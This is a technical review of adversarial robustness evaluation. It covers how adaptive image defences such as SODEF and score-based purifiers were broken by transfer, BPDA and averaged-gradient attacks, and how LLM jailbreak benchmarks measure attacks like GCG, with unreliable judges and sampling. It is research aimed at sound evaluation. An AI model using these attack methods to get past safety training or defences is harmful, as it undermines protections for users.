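The default output makes every defence look six to eight points better than its static model. With the right perturbations, SODEF does slightly worse than its static model. Lee and Kim's figure of 49.28% is even lower.

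Mao and colleagues' own results showed a sign of the problem. They had measured higher accuracy under AutoAttack (67.79%) than under 50 steps of PGD (64.64%) or the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older gradient method (63.83%). AutoAttack should have been the strongest of the three attacks, so accuracy under it should have been the lowest.

### More confidence, same boundary

The anti-adversary, a defence by Alfarra and colleagues, first gets the network's prediction for the image. It then takes two gradient steps that change the image to make the network more confident in that prediction, and classifies the result. Attacks usually reduce confidence in the correct class, and these steps are meant to cancel that reduction.

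An optimisation step that makes the network more confident in its current answer doesn't change that answer, so the defended model gives every image the same label as the undefended model, apart from rare numerical errors that disappear with a smaller step size. The two models therefore have the same adversarial perturbations.

The defence can still prevent PGD from finding adversarial examples. Take the three-pixel cat and multiply its score by 100, so that the original image scores 20. The probability of "dog" is then about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The cross-entropy gradient is tiny, but PGD uses only its sign. Now let the defence move every pixel by 0.15 twice, in the direction that favours "cat". The score rises to 110 and the probability of "dog" falls to about $10^{-48}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD has no direction in which to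 move the image. The old perturbation still works, however. At $(0.4, 0.6, 0.4)$ the score without the defence is −10, so the defence pushes the image further towards "dog" and the score ends at −100.

Attacks that use the model's scores without gradients, such as Square Attack, can run into the same numerical problem. Croce, Gowal and colleagues therefore used RayS, which needs only the predicted class. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced both models' accuracy to 66.6%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried attacks of this type and measured 86.0% on both models. That is close to the 88.0% measured without an attack, so they had probably used the attacks wrongly or stopped them too early.

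Even 66.6% overestimates the defended model's robust accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues had pointed out that perturbations built on the plain network would defeat their defence. A transfer attack with APGD confirms this, giving a robust accuracy of 63.7% for both models. RobustBench lists what appears to be the same plain network at 60.04% under the full AutoAttack. Since the two models share a decision boundary, 60.04% should be an upper bound for the defended model too.

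### Attacking the whole path

Shi and colleagues' defence requires the most computation of the nine. It runs five steps of PGD to make the outputs for two transformed copies of the image agree. It repeats this with eleven limits on how far the image may move, and keeps the version with the best agreement. The procedure takes 110 forward and backward passes plus a final forward pass, compared with one forward pass for the plain network.

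The reported 51.02% came from running the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, on the plain network and transferring the results to the defence. In the original evaluation this attack often did better than PGD, which takes many steps. A single-step attack shouldn't do that, so this was another sign that the attacks weren't working properly.

The re-test used APGD with BPDA, but changed the gradient. Standard BPDA would take the classifier's gradient at the final, purified image $x_N$. The new attack averaged the gradients along the way:

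$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\big(f(x_k),\,y\big).$$

The averaging pushes all the intermediate images towards a wrong answer. If only the last image is near the boundary, a slightly different path through the loop may undo the attack. When the earlier images are also misclassified, the loop has to move the image much further to recover the correct answer. After 1,000 iterations, robust accuracy was 3.7%. The paper has no result for the same attack without the averaging, so we can't tell how much of the drop the averaging caused.

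Inference time matters to an evaluator because an attack runs the model repeatedly. This attack runs for a thousand iterations, and the model takes 518 times as long as the plain network to classify an image. For each image attacked, the forward passes alone therefore take as long as 518,000 classifications by the plain network.

### A real gain over an undefended network

Yoon and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the image and remove it in ten steps. Each step moves the image in the direction that a score network estimates will make it more typical. They repeat the whole procedure ten times with new noise and average the classifier's probabilities. One decision takes ten runs of the classifier and 200 of the score network, because the adaptive step size requires a second run of the score network at every step.

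The original evaluation attacked the purifier with BPDA, averaging over the noise, and reported 69.71% robust accuracy. BPDA's approximation wasn't necessary, because the score network outputs a direction without computing any gradients. The purifier therefore consists of ordinary forward passes, and the attacker can differentiate it directly. APGD lowered robust accuracy to 33.7% using gradients that were exact except that the attack treated the purifier's step size as fixed. It averaged 200 gradients at each attack step, ten times as many as AutoAttack's version for random models.

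The plain classifier has no robustness, so the defence contributes all of the 33.7%. However, the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one would probably find more adversarial examples. RobustBench lists adversarially trained networks with the same architecture at more than 67%, and each classifies an image in one pass.

### When the loop works for the attacker

A defence that can change the image gives the attacker something else to exploit. The three-pixel cat has a score of 0.2, and with a limit of 0.05 per pixel the attacker can lower it by at most 0.15, so the plain model is robust. Suppose a purifier may also move each pixel by 0.05. If the attacker finds a perturbation that makes the purifier move the pixels in the harmful direction too, each pixel changes by 0.1 in total, the score drops by 0.3, and the answer becomes "dog".

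This may be what happens with Hwang and colleagues' defence, where the loop follows a second neural network that has adversarial perturbations of its own. The table compares attacks that ignore the purifier with attacks on the full defence. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and the perturbation limit for it is 12/255.

| Dataset | Static model | Defended, transfer attack | Defended, direct attack |
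|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |

On both CIFAR datasets, the purifier makes the network more robust only if the attacker doesn't know about it, and less robust otherwise. On SVHN it helps in both cases, although a longer attack reduced robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%. The static SVHN model is unusually weak, since standard adversarial training reaches more than 40%.

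Hwang and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that combined the classifier's loss with the second network's output. It did no better than the attack that ignored the defence. A good adaptive attack should be stronger, so this result suggested a problem with the adaptive attack.

An attacker can adapt to this defence without forcing all the offsets to zero or differentiating the loop. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would require the first and because the loop was too hard to differentiate. Once the loop has finished, the offsets are just numbers added to each layer, so Croce, Gowal and colleagues treated them as constants and took the gradient of the final forward pass. With this change, robust accuracy under the same 20 steps of PGD fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

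The evaluation of Wu and colleagues' defence used perturbations built on a shortened version, with 5 steps in its loop, and tested them on the full version, with 20. Because the loop starts from a random point, each step of the attack averaged four gradients. The defended model scored two points lower than its static model. When the defence was added to two other static models, the difference was at most 0.2 points.

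Mao and colleagues' published code takes its contrasting images from the same batch of attacked images, so one image's classification depends on the others. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker couldn't see or change the contrasting images, and found no gain over the static model even under transfer attacks. The optimisation loop in Qian and colleagues' defence is a single differentiable step, so the attack needed only to backpropagate through that step and restart APGD up to 100 times.

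### The neural ODE on the leaderboard

Of the nine defences, only SODEF is on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, in a version built on a larger network. RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under the best known attack. The underlying network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the neural ODE appears to add almost five points but actually lowers robust accuracy by more than two.

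The lower figure, 64.20%, counts an image as broken if either of two attacks succeeded. The first attack transferred to SODEF the perturbations that APGD had built on the plain network, and reduced the score to 65.02% on its own. The second, AutoAttack run directly on SODEF, broke some images that the first had missed.

SODEF ranks 16th, five places below its base network. If RobustBench sorted by AutoAttack scores, SODEF would rank fifth, behind only entries published in 2022 or later. SODEF and the k-winners-take-all network are the only two entries in the table that RobustBench marks as potentially unreliable.

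Whether neural ODEs belong on the leaderboard depends on how we read the third rule. Croce and colleagues' wording, taken literally, allows them, because a solver doesn't minimise a loss. But the 2022 re-test counts neural ODEs among the defences that "define their inference as an optimization process". Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein helped write both papers.

The two cases also overlap mathematically. Gradient descent on a loss $g$ with step size $\eta$ is the same as solving $dx/dt = -\nabla g(x)$ with Euler's method, the simplest ODE solver, using that step size. The same code can therefore be an optimiser or an ODE solver. SODEF's equation need not have this form, but it is trained so that its solutions settle at a stable point, much as gradient descent settles at a minimum.

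AutoAttack was wrong by seven points on SODEF, which matters more to the evaluator than the label does. The leaderboard shows a sensible figure for SODEF because somebody also ran a transfer attack, which isn't part of the standard test.

*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) added SODEF and the anti-adversary to another network from the leaderboard. The network's AutoAttack score fell from 59.53% to 57.23% with SODEF and to 58.70% with the anti-adversary. Here AutoAttack alone was enough to show SODEF's loss, perhaps because the solver or gradient method was different. The anti-adversary's small drop is odd, since that defence shouldn't move the boundary, and may come from the numerical errors mentioned above.

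Singh and colleagues' own method needs no optimisation loop during classification because it analyses the network's features only once, on the training images. It keeps the directions that matter most for each class and changes the last layer's weights accordingly. This raised the score to 61.02% without increasing inference time. Under $\ell_\infty$ transfer attacks, an adaptive version that computes the directions from the test images did slightly better than the fixed version for one training method and slightly worse for the other three.

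### How to test a model with a loop

Croce, Gowal and colleagues turned their experience into advice for evaluators:

1. Attack the static model and transfer the results. Include the perturbations that failed on the static model, and try other networks as sources.
2. Run attacks that use only scores or labels, such as Square Attack and RayS, on the defended and the static model, and check that the defended one does better.
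3. Attack the full defence with gradients where possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients are missing or vanish, add BPDA. Try several approximations, including gradients at the intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, average over the randomness or fix the seed at each step of the attack.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence. It should be stronger than the general ones.

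They didn't combine these steps into a standard test. The best attack differed from one defence to the next, although its parts all came from earlier work. For SODEF, it was a transfer attack that left out the loop. For Shi and colleagues' defence, it used the loop's intermediate images, and for Yoon and colleagues' defence, it went through the whole computation.

Despite the results, they expect that adaptive defences could bring large gains. They suggest that the heavy computation might become an advantage if each additional computation by the defender forced the attacker to do even more. This is plausible in principle, because a defender runs the loop once per image and an attacker may have to run it thousands of times. But the re-tests repeatedly revealed shortcuts that save the attacker most of the work, such as treating the offsets as constants, shortening the loop from 20 steps to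 5, or attacking the static model. A defence would have to block such shortcuts before its extra computation could protect it.

### Newer defences, mostly for CLIP

Much of the recent work defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP turns an image and several captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for models of this size, so defending them at test time is attractive. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two such defences, R-TPT and TAPT, which optimise the model's prompts separately for each test image.

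*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) tested a defence called TTC, which counterattacks by using five steps of PGD to push the image's embedding away from where it started. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, TTC's average accuracy over six datasets was 16.46% under PGD and 1.28% under an attack that TTC's own designers had proposed for testing it.

ATAC, Su and Balogh's own defence, has no optimisation loop. It rotates and flips the image, measures how the embedding moves, and uses those movements to shift the embedding if they agree. Its average accuracy fell from 76.67% under PGD to 7.21% under an adaptive attack, a relative drop of over 90%. Su and Balogh call what remains "nontrivial robustness", and it is more than TTC keeps.

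ATAC's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had already looked suspicious, because it classified 91.80% of attacked images correctly but only 79.39% of clean ones. When Su and Balogh raised the perturbation limit to 127.5/255, accuracy under attack rose to 98.25%. They explain that PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the perturbation indicates the right answer and ATAC only has to reverse it. Stopping the attack at the first misclassification reduced accuracy to 59.70%. For SODEF, stopping early had made the transferred attack weaker, so an evaluator should try the attack both with and without early stopping.

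R-TPT averaged 33.05% accuracy over 13 datasets under PGD, but Su and Balogh didn't run an adaptive attack on it. R-TPT took 916 seconds to classify 1,000 images, while plain CLIP took under four seconds.

Many evaluations still attack the model without its defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its perturbations on CLIP alone and calls this the standard white-box setting for such defences. Its attacker knows the public model but not that a defence exists. That may be realistic for some uses, but in RobustBench's terms it is a transfer attack, and Hwang and colleagues' purifier also appeared robust to a transfer attack.

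*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) concedes that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) notes that many earlier methods for repairing images failed against BPDA, and names one exception, which uses a variational autoencoder. But surviving BPDA isn't enough to show that a defence is robust, since DiffPure also survived BPDA but failed under exact gradients.

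No defence of this kind since 2025 appears to have kept a large gain under a thorough adaptive attack. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) comes closest to a clear result. It protects Tent, a method that updates a network during testing to make its predictions more certain. The protected version scored about 73% under transfer attacks built with either PGD or AutoAttack, but it scored only slightly higher than unprotected Tent when the attacker targeted the defence itself. The paper limits its claim to transfer attacks and describes the adaptive attacker as an open challenge.

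## How the three conditions apply to language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Robustness tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attacker gets a harmful reply anyway, known as a jailbreak. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set up a public leaderboard using RobustBench's code, and five of the eight people who wrote the RobustBench paper also worked on JailbreakBench. Neither benchmark could copy RobustBench's three conditions, because an ordinary chatbot has no gradient with respect to its text input and usually gives different answers to the same question.

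### Gradients stop at the words

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how to change each embedding. But the attacker can only submit tokens, and almost no point between two embeddings corresponds to a token.

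Going back to the nearest token is a rounding step, like the one that stopped PGD on the three-pixel cat, but much coarser. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and the input is at 1. If the gradient points upwards, a step that ends below 2 rounds back to 1. A larger step rounds to 3, where the slope measured at 1 may no longer apply.

Attackers can still use gradients to suggest replacements, but they have to test each suggestion by running the model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) counts 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward passes per request for GCG, the best-known attack of this kind. GCG therefore computes about a quarter as many gradients per request as AutoAttack does for a surviving image, but it needs more than 30 times as many runs of the model.

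GCG can still miss most of the attacks that would succeed. On Llama 2 7B, Chao and colleagues measured a 3% success rate for GCG and 90% for an attack that uses the model's output probabilities but no gradients. On Vicuna, another open model, the rates were 80% and 89%. In an image classifier, a gap as large as the one on Llama 2 would suggest gradient masking. Here, part of the gap probably comes from the second attack's starting point, which people had tuned by hand.

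A gradient attack also needs a loss, and a reply has no single correct class to push away from. Most attacks therefore raise the probability of a fixed target text that comes with the benchmark. Beyer and colleagues point out that a model whose replies normally begin differently from this text will look more robust than it is.

Training against one attack can distort the comparison too. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, and the attack then succeeded on 5.9% of requests to that model, compared with 31.8% of requests to Llama 2 7B. But Llama 2 7B was more robust when averaged over all the attacks.

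### Sampled answers

For each position in its reply, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. This calculation is deterministic apart from rounding. The randomness comes afterwards, when the software draws a token according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

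RobustBench excludes random models, whereas HarmBench and JailbreakBench remove the randomness by using greedy decoding. HarmBench does this for efficiency and JailbreakBench for reproducibility. Fixing a random seed would preserve the expected score for a single attempt, but greedy decoding can change it. Suppose a model answers each of ten harmful requests with a refusal 80% of the time and a harmful reply 20% of the time, and the first token determines which. Greedy decoding gives ten refusals and an attack success rate of 0%, but a user who receives sampled replies gets a harmful one 20% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, greedy decoding would overstate the danger, with a success rate of 100% instead of 80%.

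Greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable either. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose five replies did not all get the same label.

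| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The likely cause is the rounding on graphics processors that AutoAttack's tolerance of 0.0001 allows for. This rounding rarely changes an image classifier's answer, but a 512-token reply involves 512 choices, and one changed token can alter everything after it. If each choice had a 0.1% chance of changing, about 40% of replies that long would differ somewhere.

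Some of the changes came from the labelling. For nine requests, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0, but Claude did not give them all the same label. This accounts for at least nine of Qwen's 81 changes at that temperature. Having three labels instead of two also increased the number of changes. Across all 20 replies per request, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average, but for only 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

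For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of the five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Because the single reply is one of the five, agreement with a separate set would be somewhat lower. These are small models answering plain requests, and larger models or requests altered by an attacker may behave differently.

### Counting one reply or the best of fifty

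A majority label doesn't measure the risk from someone who repeats a request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2 on 100 requests, sampling 49 replies to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

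Both can be true because the average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread over the requests. If two requests out of ten always succeed and eight never do, the average is 0.2, and so is the share of requests that succeed at least once. If each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time, the average is still 0.2, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 replies.

Published comparisons have mixed the two counts. Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, but their method generated 392 replies per request and kept the one a scoring model rated highest, while GCG generated only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another published comparison and simply sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B at temperature 2. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88%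 reported for the best attack in that comparison.

The 83% figure is probably too high as a measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues note that many of the 160 requests were harmless, and every extra reply is another chance for a labelling error. If the labelling model wrongly reported success on 1% of replies, about 39% of requests would have at least one false success in 50 replies.

Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, sampling gives every possible reply some probability, so an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed against any model. A score for a sampled model therefore needs a fixed number of attempts, just as an image test needs a limit on the perturbation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad reply, then extrapolates to the number of queries expected after release. The forecast relies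 on the test queries being similar to those that users will send.

### Reasoning before the answer

RobustBench's ban on optimisation loops assumes that a model produces its answer in one forward pass. A language model's forward pass produces one token, which the software adds to the input before running the model again. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. This process resembles a search, and an attacker has to run all of it on every attempt.

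A reasoning model's chain of steps differs from the loops in the adaptive image defences in two ways. Those loops lower a loss that the designer wrote down, whereas a reasoning model has no such loss while it answers, and a later step may be worse than an earlier one. An attacker could also often differentiate through the image loops with extra computation, but each reasoning step ends in the choice of a token, which blocks the gradient. The whole computation is therefore more like a long chain of random rounding steps. A system that writes several answers and returns the one that another model scores highest does have an explicit objective. Read literally, RobustBench's rule would exclude that system but not the reasoning model alone.

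Reasoning also makes reply length matter more. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens could change the success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching tests that earlier papers used, so they fixed it at 512 in HarmBench. JailbreakBench generates 150 tokens by default. A model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering would be cut off in both benchmarks, and it could look safe because it hadn't finished. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete reply. Both benchmarks date from early 2024, and their original tests included no reasoning models.

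### Deciding whether an attack worked

A test image comes with a known label, but a language model's reply does not, so most evaluations use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether the reply is harmful.

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to judge whether an attack had succeeded, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 examples that three experts had labelled. They chose Llama 3 70B, which agreed with the experts on 90.7% of the examples, over GPT-4, which agreed on 90.3%, partly because Llama's weights are public. HarmBench's judge agreed on only 78.3%, largely because it flagged many harmless replies.

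The judge that JailbreakBench chose labelled 11.6% of the harmless examples as harmful. These errors must be concentrated in certain kinds of reply, because JailbreakBench reports success rates of 0% for several attacks on 100 requests each, which would be almost impossible if the judge counted any failed attack as a success about one time in nine. An attack or defence that produces more of those replies will get a distorted score.

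Chouldechova and colleagues show how this affects a comparison. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is its false positive rate. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one model, its measured rate is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the other, it is 46%.

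Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million replies, and the judges' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that in adversarial tests the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, far below the agreement the two benchmarks report. The study attributes this poor performance to replies that differ from those used to validate the judges.

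A language model's score can overstate its robustness, because an attack may miss harmful replies. Unlike RobustBench's score for a deterministic model, it can also understate robustness, because a judge may label harmless replies as harmful.

### Which defences the benchmarks accept

HarmBench has the closest parallel to RobustBench's conditions, since its main comparison covers only defences that change the model itself, such as safety training, and leaves out filters and other components around the model. Mazeika and colleagues explain that each such component needs its own adaptive attack, so a fixed set of attacks can't show whether it works. Croce and colleagues gave much the same reason for excluding some image defences.

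Chao and colleagues, by contrast, accept any defence and any type of attack, and they flag defences that refuse more than 90 of 100 harmless requests.

| | RobustBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the input | Fixed perturbation size | None | None |
| Randomness | Excludes random models | Greedy decoding | Greedy decoding, but accepts random defences |
| Output | One class | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
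| Who decides | Known label | Trained Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 70B |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, plus any stronger results | 18 in the first comparison | Whatever researchers submit |
| Defences | Three conditions | Changes to the model, in the main comparison | Any |

HarmBench uses a separate text-matching test for copyrighted material.

JailbreakBench's openness lets in defences whose robustness its tests may overstate. One defence in its first tests replaces each word with a synonym with 5% probability, so it is random even under greedy decoding. On Vicuna, it cut one attack's success rate from 89% to 2%. But this was a transfer attack, using prompts built for the undefended model. Chao and colleagues say that such tests give only a lower bound on the attack success rate. Several image defences also seemed robust under transfer attacks but then failed under direct ones.

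### Is the problem well enough defined?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already broken many defences for image classifiers.

An image test has a known label and a limit on the perturbation, so every model has an exact robust accuracy, even if nobody can compute it. For language models, "harmful" has no formal definition, and limiting the change to the input makes little sense when the model should never give certain replies to any input. Without a formal definition or a limit, researchers can't say precisely what a defence should achieve. Automated attacks are also weaker on text, and Rando and colleagues report that human experts often find the best attacks.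 Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues expect the next decade to go no better than the last, because the field made so little progress on the simpler image problem.

They also answer several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than defending a classifier, because a classifier must still recognise real cats while a chatbot only has to avoid certain content. They reply that the same content can take many forms, including pieces that look harmless separately, so it is hard to check that a model never produces it. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that most models still fail under the strongest attacks.

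A stronger objection is that researchers are finally studying the real problem instead of a toy version. An image classifier that withstands changes of 8/255 may still fail in many other ways. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating real weaknesses is useful even when the harm can't be defined exactly. For scientific work, however, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, like the one the perturbation limit provided for images. RobustBench's conditions narrow the problem further, yet some of its scores were still wrong by several points.

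Beyer and colleagues share much of the criticism but are also optimistic, because image generation advanced quickly although its standard metrics were flawed. Their argument is most convincing when improvements are large. With 100 requests and a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction, compared with one point for 10,000 images. JailbreakBench could therefore detect a defence that halves the success rate, but not a gain of one or two points like those that decided the top places on RobustBench.

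## Attempts to test the excluded models by a standard procedure

Croce and colleagues promised to lift RobustBench's restrictions if reliable standard tests for the excluded models appeared. Four lines of work could lead to such a test: searching for adaptive attacks automatically, detecting when an attack has failed, letting AI agents write the attack, and proving robustness without an attack. Each could allow RobustBench to relax at least one of the three restrictions, but so far none gives a score that it could rank alongside its AutoAttack figures.

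### Searching for the attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, partly disagreed. They noticed that experts keep reusing the same components, so they built a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that searches through combinations of them. Each combination has three parts:

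1. A simplified copy of the model. The tool can delete any layer whose output has the same size as its input. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, with a choice of three replacements: the identity function, a single convolution, or a small two-layer network. It trains the last two to imitate the original layer.
2. An attack and its settings. There are eight attacks, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack. The settings include the number of steps, the number of restarts and whether to average gradients with EOT.
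3. A loss. There are five basic functions, including cross-entropy and DLR. The tool can compute each from logits or probabilities, and can push the image away from the correct class, towards a particular wrong class, or both.

The tool uses the simplified copy only to build perturbations. It then checks each one on the real model, so it can't report a false success.

The tool has far too many combinations to try them all, so it searches in stages. It first chooses the simplified copy by trying every possible replacement and deletion with one attack, APGD on cross-entropy. Then it looks for three attacks to run in sequence. For the first, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, using the results so far to choose the settings of the next candidate. It tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and keeps the best one. The search for the second attack uses only the images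 on which the first failed, and the search for the third uses only those on which both failed.

Each of these searches requires $64 \times 100 + 16 \times 200 + 4 \times 400 = 11{,}200$ single-image attacks. That is slightly more than the 10,000 needed to attack the whole CIFAR-10 test set once, whereas trying all 64 candidates on the whole set would take 640,000.

Yao and colleagues compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 defences, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so it could run on all of them. The table gives the robust accuracy of some of these defences on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

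| Defence | Limit | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| The same network, larger time budget | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| Adversarially trained network with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
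| Energy-based classifier | 8/255 | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| The same classifier with two added layers that obstruct gradients | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 |

On ten of the 24 models, the tool fooled the model on a larger share of images than AutoAttack did, by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points. On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the scores differed by at most 0.08 points, so AutoAttack works almost as well as the tool on models that already meet the three conditions.

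The energy-based classifier is the best argument for relaxing the rule about gradients. One of its two added layers compresses the image as a JPEG file, and the other distorts the output probabilities. Under AutoAttack, the layers seemed to add ten points of robustness. When the tool deleted the layer that distorts the outputs, the score returned to within 0.1 points of the plain classifier's. Croce and colleagues had doubted that choosing a BPDA replacement could become a fixed procedure. The best replacement does depend on the defence, but a program can try all three. For thermometer encoding, 50 steps of APGD left 18.5% accuracy with the identity function and 3.7% with the two-layer network. For one network with JPEG compression, the identity function worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy against 14.9%.

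With the default budget, the tool would report 63.56% for the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy is at most 17.70%, an error of 46 points. Finding the lower figure took a budget of 30 seconds per image for each attack, compared with a default of at most three, and the resulting attack ran for 38 hours. An evaluator is unlikely to spend that long without already suspecting that the default budget is too small. The 50.8 points at the top of the range also needed special settings. For that result, the tool used a sequence of eight attacks instead of three against a classifier that can reject suspicious images.

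The tool can handle some random models because EOT is among its settings, but it would be much less useful for purifiers. A purifier returns an image of the same size as its input, so the tool could delete it or replace it with the identity function. That does little against DiffPure, so somebody would first have to add better gradient methods to the search space. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new types of attack. The search can make up for some gaps, though. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed the kind of attack they credit for this result, the tool found another that reduced accuracy to 2.31%.

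A standard test also has to give the same result each time. Over three runs, the tool's scores had a standard deviation below 0.2 points, which is fairly good, although gaps of less than a point decide some of RobustBench's top places. The choice of software can matter much more. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and scored them by how close their perturbations came to the smallest that any of the attacks had found. For perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library, which starts the attack five times by default and so uses up the allowed passes. A leaderboard therefore has to use the same code and settings for every model, as RobustBench does by running AutoAttack itself.

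### Signs that an attack has failed

A test that could recognise its own failures would at least warn users about cases like the k-winners-take-all network. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six measurable signs and match each with a remedy:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
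| Noisy gradients | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the gradients, as in EOT |
| Faulty code | The last image doesn't fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best image found |
| Attack stopped too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the loss's total range | More or larger steps |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The image fools the simplified model but not the real one | Change the loss or the simplified model |
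| Attack gets stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Before the attack, the evaluator checks for missing and noisy gradients on ten images and fixes any problems. They then run the attack and check for the next three signs. If the attack still fails and none of these signs has appeared, they try it without a limit on the size of the perturbation.

The indicator for noisy gradients would also flag some deterministic models that AutoAttack's randomness check misses, such as the defence that seeds its noise with a hash of the pixels.

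Pintor and colleagues tried the procedure on seven defences, most of which had misleading original evaluations. The figures below are robust accuracies in per cent, each measured on only 100 images. The APGD column gives the lower result from APGD's two losses. APGD can't attack the JPEG defence directly, so its figure there comes from a transfer attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD | After the remedies |
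|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Diverse ensemble | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on distance to the boundary | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with distorted outputs | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75 | 2 | 3 |

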